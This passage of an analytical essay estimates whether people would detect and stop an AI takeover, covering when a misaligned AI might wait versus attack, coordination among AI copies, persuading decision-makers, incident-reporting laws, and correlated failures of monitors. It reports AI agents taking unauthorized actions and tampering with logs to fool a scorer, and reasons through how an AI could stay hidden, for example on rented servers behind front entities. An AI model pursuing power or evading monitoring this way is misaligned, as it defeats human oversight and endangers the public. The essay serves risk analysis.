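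Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers regularly retrain and replace their models. In the earlier illustration, an AI slightly weaker than its opponents had a 26 percent chance of winning, and one 1.3 times as strong had a 93 percent chance. Suppose that an AI cares only about winning, and let *s* be its chance of reaching the stronger position before anyone catches, retrains or replaces it. Waiting is the better choice if

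0.93 × *s* > 0.26, or *s* > 28 percent.

An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might estimate *s* at 10 percent. It would attack immediately and lose about three times in four, which is the public failure that defenders of the objection predict. However, an AI that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced, so it could wait.

Some people think AIs will pass quickly through the stage at which they might try to take over and fail. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* saw only a very narrow range between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover. Another asked whether the range was that narrow for humans, and thought it plausible only if the damage had to be as great as taking over a country, since killing many people takes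 much less ability.

Some capable AIs already act without waiting. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Redwood Research likewise described OpenAI's agents as seeking a higher score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. These cases make it hard to maintain that every AI able to do harm will be patient, but they are not evidence that patient AIs don't exist, because a patient AI would have done nothing for investigators to study.

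### Many copies or many kinds

The waiting argument also requires that no reckless AI exposes the others, a condition less likely to hold if there are many different kinds of AI. Hubinger expected advanced AIs to be much alike. Training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer can deploy many copies. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train a competitor. Those that train their own, such as a government that distrusts a foreign supplier, will copy a design that worked to avoid an expensive failure. If the first system helps build the next, both will probably have similar faults.

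Hubinger argued that in that world, AIs would be either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy. If they were untrustworthy, they would find it easy to coordinate and could turn on people at the same moment, so nobody would see an isolated failure first.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are 20 AI systems and that each has a 5 percent chance of making a premature, visible attempt to gain power. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

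1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

If all 20 AIs are copies that reach the same decision, the chance is 5 percent. Different AIs also have more reason to hurry, because another with different goals might act first.

Hubinger's critic agreed that AIs would share the same basic methods but expected developers to train them on different data for different jobs, which could give them different motives. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, this later training mostly determines which task it does, without changing its aims.

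The July incidents give some support to both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in similar ways, and both companies partly blamed the environments in which they train models by trial and error. Competing developers can therefore produce the same fault, as Hubinger expected. But many of the agents on OpenAI's message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, so agents built on a handful of models did not all make the same decision. The agents coordinated on a large scale, but investigators still detected them.

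### Winning people over

An AI that persuades its opponents does not have to fight them, and Kokotajlo argued that it would only have to reassure powerful people. He wrote that an unaligned AI faced only "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who liked to write blog posts about it. He also doubted that rival AIs would expose one another, because all of them would gain if people stopped listening to safety advocates. As a precedent, he cited European empires, which conquered other peoples while fighting among themselves. If he is right, having many kinds of AI offers less protection than the calculation suggests.

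His description of the opposition is out of date. Laboratory employees signed the petition, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describe nationwide protests against data centers in July. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. An AI would now have to win over or discredit some of the most prominent people in its own industry, and that would be harder to do unnoticed.

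Still, the AI needs to convince only the people who decide on safeguards, and they have reasons to want good news. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and American officials fear that slowing down would give China the lead. These decision-makers would welcome a test result suggesting that a model was safe, whether or not the model had helped produce it. The public might be no better placed to object. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that societies may no longer hear warnings as they once did, because political groups get their information from separate, algorithmically selected sources.

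### Harm that people explain away

People may feel the harm and still not learn from it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that argues for halting the development of more general AI, lists what an effective response requires. The event must come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. It must also lead them to blame AI and to want less AI development instead of more. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready.

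Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful event has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the six conditions that come before the policy, and that the conditions are independent. The event then has a 26 percent chance of meeting all six (0.8^6). With five such events, the chance that at least one meets all six rises to 78 percent (1 − 0.74^5). This favors the objection only if each event is as surprising as the last, but people get used to repeated harm.

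Armed robots can be used in public view without provoking lasting opposition. When police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, people in the region were outraged, but no lasting response followed. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the media covered such assaults as defense-industry news. People who see machines destroyed instead of soldiers may want their own army to buy more of them.

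Cyberattacks that disrupt daily life may draw more attention than technically skilled ones, though skill is the better evidence of danger. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never touched the pipeline's control systems, but drivers lined up for gasoline and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and drew little attention outside the security profession. An attack that does frighten people may lead them to buy more AI for defense. Anthropic made the case for doing so after the 2025 espionage campaign, arguing that the abilities attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for cyber defense.

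People can also blame the human attacker and overlook the AI they used, as in the Binance theft. In a pandemic, they might not suspect AI, since a pathogen designed with its help could look the same as a natural one. However, most of the events in the post involve people misusing AI or armies adopting it. An AI acting on its own, as in July, is easier to blame, at least when its developer admits what happened.

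### What past warnings achieved

The harm an accident does is a poor guide to how strongly regulators and industry respond. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Yet federal regulators stopped granting licenses for about a year and tightened the rules on training and control rooms, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, although utilities had already been canceling orders before the accident.

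In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the cooling, but they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island valve failed. The first event gave experts the evidence they needed, but a strong response came only after the second frightened the public.

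Covid-19 killed far more people and led to less prevention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the excess deaths at 15 to 35 million and notes how little countries have since spent on cheap precautions such as stockpiles of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. In May 2025, President Trump did respond to one possible cause. He ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or contagious, in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended federal funding for it in the United States until the government had written stricter rules. The order came more than five years after the outbreak, and nobody had established whether the virus came from a laboratory. A government can therefore act without firm attribution if its leaders already suspect the cause, but it may take years.

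AI companies responded much faster in 2026. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. OpenAI also installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it.

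Public attention to AI risk rose most after an event that harmed nobody. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears that AI could cause human extinction. His announcement drew 159 million views, and a worry most people had dismissed as fantasy became a mainstream topic (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). The chief executives of leading AI companies increased the attention by calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). The response to Coxon's resignation is evidence that people can take a warning seriously before they suffer harm. That may change little in the short run, as OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose misbehavior is harder to monitor (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

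Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

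Forecasters measured the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. He expected Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had spoken in September of gaining an extra year or two.

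All these estimates come from one model of takeoff, so their agreement is weak evidence. Still, the conflict branch tends to overlook how little time a quick response to a recognized danger may gain. In 2026 people correctly identified a danger and the companies responsible acted within weeks, but the measures with published estimates gained days or weeks. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

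### Putting incidents on record

Some states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report failures, which could keep small harms from being dismissed as routine. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report.

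California's definition covers deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from the theft of its files. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The clause most relevant to a quiet takeover requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke such behavior.

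Each report gives the date of an incident, the developer involved and a description. Officials who received several reports could see patterns that individual victims could not, such as failures becoming more frequent or models from different companies misbehaving in the same way. The reports would also include some failed attempts at concealment, which are the early mistakes that, according to the waiting argument, people will not see.

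The July attack shows two weaknesses in the rules. Nobody died, so the duty to report would depend on the deception clause. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception, and the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. But they did this mainly to fool a scorer, so a company could argue that the clause did not apply. The time limits would not have led to earlier discovery either, because they start only when the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI found the evidence on July 20 and went public on July 21, before a report would have been due under New York's limit (July 23) or California's (August 4).

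The public may not learn much from the reports, because California keeps them confidential and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. Developers also make the initial decision about whether an incident must be reported. In New York, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

The laws would miss an AI that persuades people without breaking a rule, and one that its developer never catches. They would also miss a copy running on servers rented through a front entity, because no developer would be watching it. California also lets the public file reports, so a victim of such a copy could alert the state if they noticed the harm and suspected an AI.

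## Combining the estimates into a verdict

When a member of the public reports a suspected AI to a state office, the report helps only if officials understand it and act in time. The same is true of a satellite picture or a bank's suspicion. To judge the objection, the separate estimates therefore have to be joined. The chance that traces save the situation is

P(seen) × P(recognized) × P(attributed) × P(effective action in time).

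A trace is "seen" when someone outside the scheme notices it, "recognized" when someone concludes that it comes from a hostile or illicit project, and "attributed" when investigators establish that an AI is behind it. Action is effective if it prevents the takeover before the point of no return.

Each factor has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Investigators who already know that a factory is an illegal arms plant will search hard for whoever runs it, so they are more likely to find an AI there than at a factory nobody suspects. Ignoring this makes the product too small.

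Most of the measured evidence concerns the first factor. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and do not specify what response should follow. Most values for the later factors are therefore illustrative.

Multiplying many probabilities can also give a small result even when each one is high. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticizes a blogger who split the case for an AI catastrophe into five stages and multiplied their probabilities. Even if each stage is 80 percent likely, all five happen only about one time in three. The same arithmetic can make it look unlikely that an AI project could stay hidden. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a secret project that breaks an AI treaty must stay undetected and also progress fast enough, and the forecasters put the chance that it does both below 10 percent. A small product is informative only if every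 step is necessary. Attributing the traces to an AI is sometimes unnecessary, because the authorities may close an unlicensed weapons factory without learning that an AI runs it.

### Many chances to notice

Defenders of the objection can point out that no single watcher has to be good. Suppose that satellites, electricity records, bank checks, AI companies' own monitoring and talkative insiders each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a takeover attempt. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one notices is

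1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent.

Different methods can cover one another's weaknesses. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data center on the seabed would be much harder to detect once finished. But few firms make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so investigators could watch those firms and ships during construction.

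Time helps the watchers too. If a hidden project has a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, the chance of discovery within two years is

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71 percent,

and within four years it is 91 percent.

Whether 5 percent a month is realistic depends partly on how many people know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled the chance that a conspiracy leaks within *t* years as

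1 − e^(−*φt*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here *N* is the number of people who know and *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance (exposed after about six years), the Tuskegee syphilis study (25 years) and faulty forensic work at the FBI (six years). His estimates of *p* range from about 4 to 245 in a million. For leaks alone to produce a 5 percent monthly chance of exposure, about 234,000 people would have to know at the lowest rate and about 3,900 at the highest.

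An AI that confided in 50 people would be much safer, with about a 0.1 percent chance of being exposed by a leak over five years at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 6 percent at his highest. He probably overstated how many people knew each secret, which makes his rates too low, but he also used only secrets that came out, which may make them too high. His model leaves out discovery by outsiders, so a project with few confidants could still have a 5 percent chance of exposure each month if it left strong physical traces.

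### When the watchers fail together

The 83 percent figure depends on the five channels being independent. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 30 percent. If a common cause decides the result for all five in half of cases and they are independent in the rest, the chance is 57 percent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example about methods for making AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail in one case out of ten billion if independent, but in one case out of ten if perfectly correlated.

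Common causes of failure are easy to find, such as the reassurances from insiders that regulators relied on at Danske Bank. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise and may make electronic communications less secure. These changes could weaken several channels at once, although the article also argues that they would make human spies more important.

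The monthly calculation has a similar weakness. Suppose half the hidden projects face a 10 percent chance of discovery each month and the other half face none. The average chance in the first month is still 5 percent, but after two years people will have discovered only 46 percent of the projects, and they will never discover more than half. An AI that chose its methods carefully would try to be in the half that nobody discovers.

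Critics of the objection can also concede that somebody will almost certainly see something. With a 95 percent chance that a trace is seen, a 40 percent chance of recognition, and a 50 percent chance each for attribution and effective action, the result is

0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9.5 percent.

Perfect detection would raise this only to 10 percent, while doubling the chance of recognition would raise it to 19 percent.

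Defenders can answer that a takeover leaves more than one trace, and each gives people another chance. If people have a 9.5 percent chance of success with each of five traces, they have a 39 percent chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.905^5). But this calculation assumes that the later steps are also independent. If the same officials handle all five traces, and any reason for rejecting one applies to the others, the chance cannot rise above 10 percent.

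### A takeover that needs a large buildout

Suppose first that an AI cannot win without gigawatt data centers and robot factories of its own, and tries to build them without permission. The estimate has to include the chance that the authorities stop the project without learning about the AI, which changes the formula to

seen × recognized × (attributed × stopped if attributed + not attributed × stopped anyway).

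The central estimates give 0.95 × 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 47 percent. The last column of the table shows how the result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay the same.

| Input | Basis | Estimate | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Earlier judgement for a hidden gigawatt site | 95% | 90–99% | 45–49% |
| Recognized | Illustrative; outsiders identified three known secret nuclear plants before completion | 80% | 10–90% | 6–53% |
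| Attributed to an AI | Illustrative | 60% | 30–80% | 43–50% |
| Stopped in time, if attributed | Illustrative | 70% | 30–90% | 29–56% |
| Stopped in time, if not attributed | Illustrative | 50% | 20–70% | 38–53% |

The lower end for "seen" is close to the target for nuclear inspections. International safeguards aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But nuclear inspectors have legal rights of access, and nobody has such rights over robot factories.

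Better detection would hardly change the result, because detection is already good. The estimate for recognition changes the result most, because its range includes a buildout that governments and investors approve, like the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. In that case nearly everyone sees the factories, but perhaps one observer in ten suspects what they are for. The result is then about 6 percent, even though the AI has built more than in any scenario where it builds in secret. For a reader who is sure that the buildout would be secret, the speed and force of the response matter most.

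### A takeover on existing computers

Now suppose the AI can win using 10 megawatts of rented or hijacked computing, enough to run roughly 10,000 copies. The same formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 3 percent.

| Input | Basis | Estimate | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Illustrative; the load would be 1.2% of capacity at a site like Abilene | 50% | 20–90% | 1.2–5.4% |
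| Recognized | Danske's Estonian branch had reported about a tenth as many customers as investigators later found suspicious | 20% | 5–60% | 0.8–9% |
| Attributed to an AI | Illustrative | 50% | 20–80% | 1.8–4.2% |
| Stopped in time, if attributed | Illustrative | 50% | 20–80% | 1.5–4.5% |
| Stopped in time, if not attributed | Illustrative; the AI can rent elsewhere | 10% | 0–30% | 2.5–4% |

The estimate for recognition is twice the Danske figure because most banks and cloud companies are probably more honest than that branch was. Recognition again affects the result most, but improving any one input alone does not raise the result above 9 percent. With every input at the top of its range, the result is 38 percent.

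Finding more chips would contribute little to such an improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips if they agreed to inspect each other. An AI on rented servers would probably be using chips that inspectors had already traced, so inspectors would also have to know what the chips were running. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for checking this are not ready to deploy.

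The 3 percent figure leaves out the chance that an AI gives itself away by attacking too early. In the earlier illustration, 20 different AIs had a 64 percent chance of at least one premature attempt, and a harmful event had a 26 percent chance of convincing people that AI was dangerous. With a 50 percent chance of effective action, this second route to safety has a probability of about 8 percent (0.64 × 0.26 × 0.5). If the two routes are independent, the total is about 11 percent. If the 20 AIs are copies that decide alike, the chance of a premature attempt is only 5 percent and the total is about 4 percent.

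Combining the two assessments requires estimating how likely it is that an AI needs a large buildout. An AI with a choice would probably avoid one, so this is the chance that the quieter method cannot work. Using 47 percent for the case with a large buildout and 3 percent for the case without one, the overall result is 43 percent if the chance of needing a buildout is 90 percent, 25 percent if it is 50 percent, and 7 percent if it is 10 percent. The dispute over what an AI could borrow therefore affects the verdict far more than any plausible improvement in satellites.

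### Common errors in the calculation

A judge who treats news reports, public databases and satellite images as three independent channels could count one trace twice, because Epoch AI's analysts mostly use satellite images to follow up leads from the other two. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI has acknowledged that some sites are too obscure for any news, rumor or database to mention. All three channels could miss such a site. Satellite images are more independent when analysts use them to check an owner's statements about a known site, as the Federation of American Scientists study did.

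Treating "seen" as "understood" has a larger effect. A judge who stopped after the first factor would report 95 percent instead of 47 percent for the large buildout, and 50 percent instead of 3 percent for the rented servers.

Ignoring time can also make detection look successful when it would come too late. With a 5 percent monthly chance of discovery, people discover 71 percent of projects within two years. But if the point of no return comes at the end of those two years and people need 18 months to understand a discovery and respond, only a discovery in the first six months leaves enough time. The chance of that is 26 percent (1 − 0.95^6). If the AI needs only five months in total, as in the fastest failures in EleutherAI's model, no discovery would come early enough.

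The remaining error is to assume that the watchers do not rely on AI themselves. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to analyze the log of the break-in by OpenAI's models. If banks, cloud companies and intelligence agencies all use similar models, they may overlook the same things. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

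Those models are now old, but two earlier studies suggest that progress will not remove the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were also more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. An AI might therefore be most likely to escape notice when the people watching for it use a closely related model, even if that model is not trying to help it.

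Shared errors can also cause false alarms. All three of Spiro's models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, so watchers who relied on them might all become alarmed at the same harmless thing. Spiro did not detect the models' errors spreading to human forecasters, but his sample was too small to rule it out. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Officials with less forecasting experience might defer more. A judge should count watchers who depend on closely related models as one channel until someone shows that those models make different mistakes.
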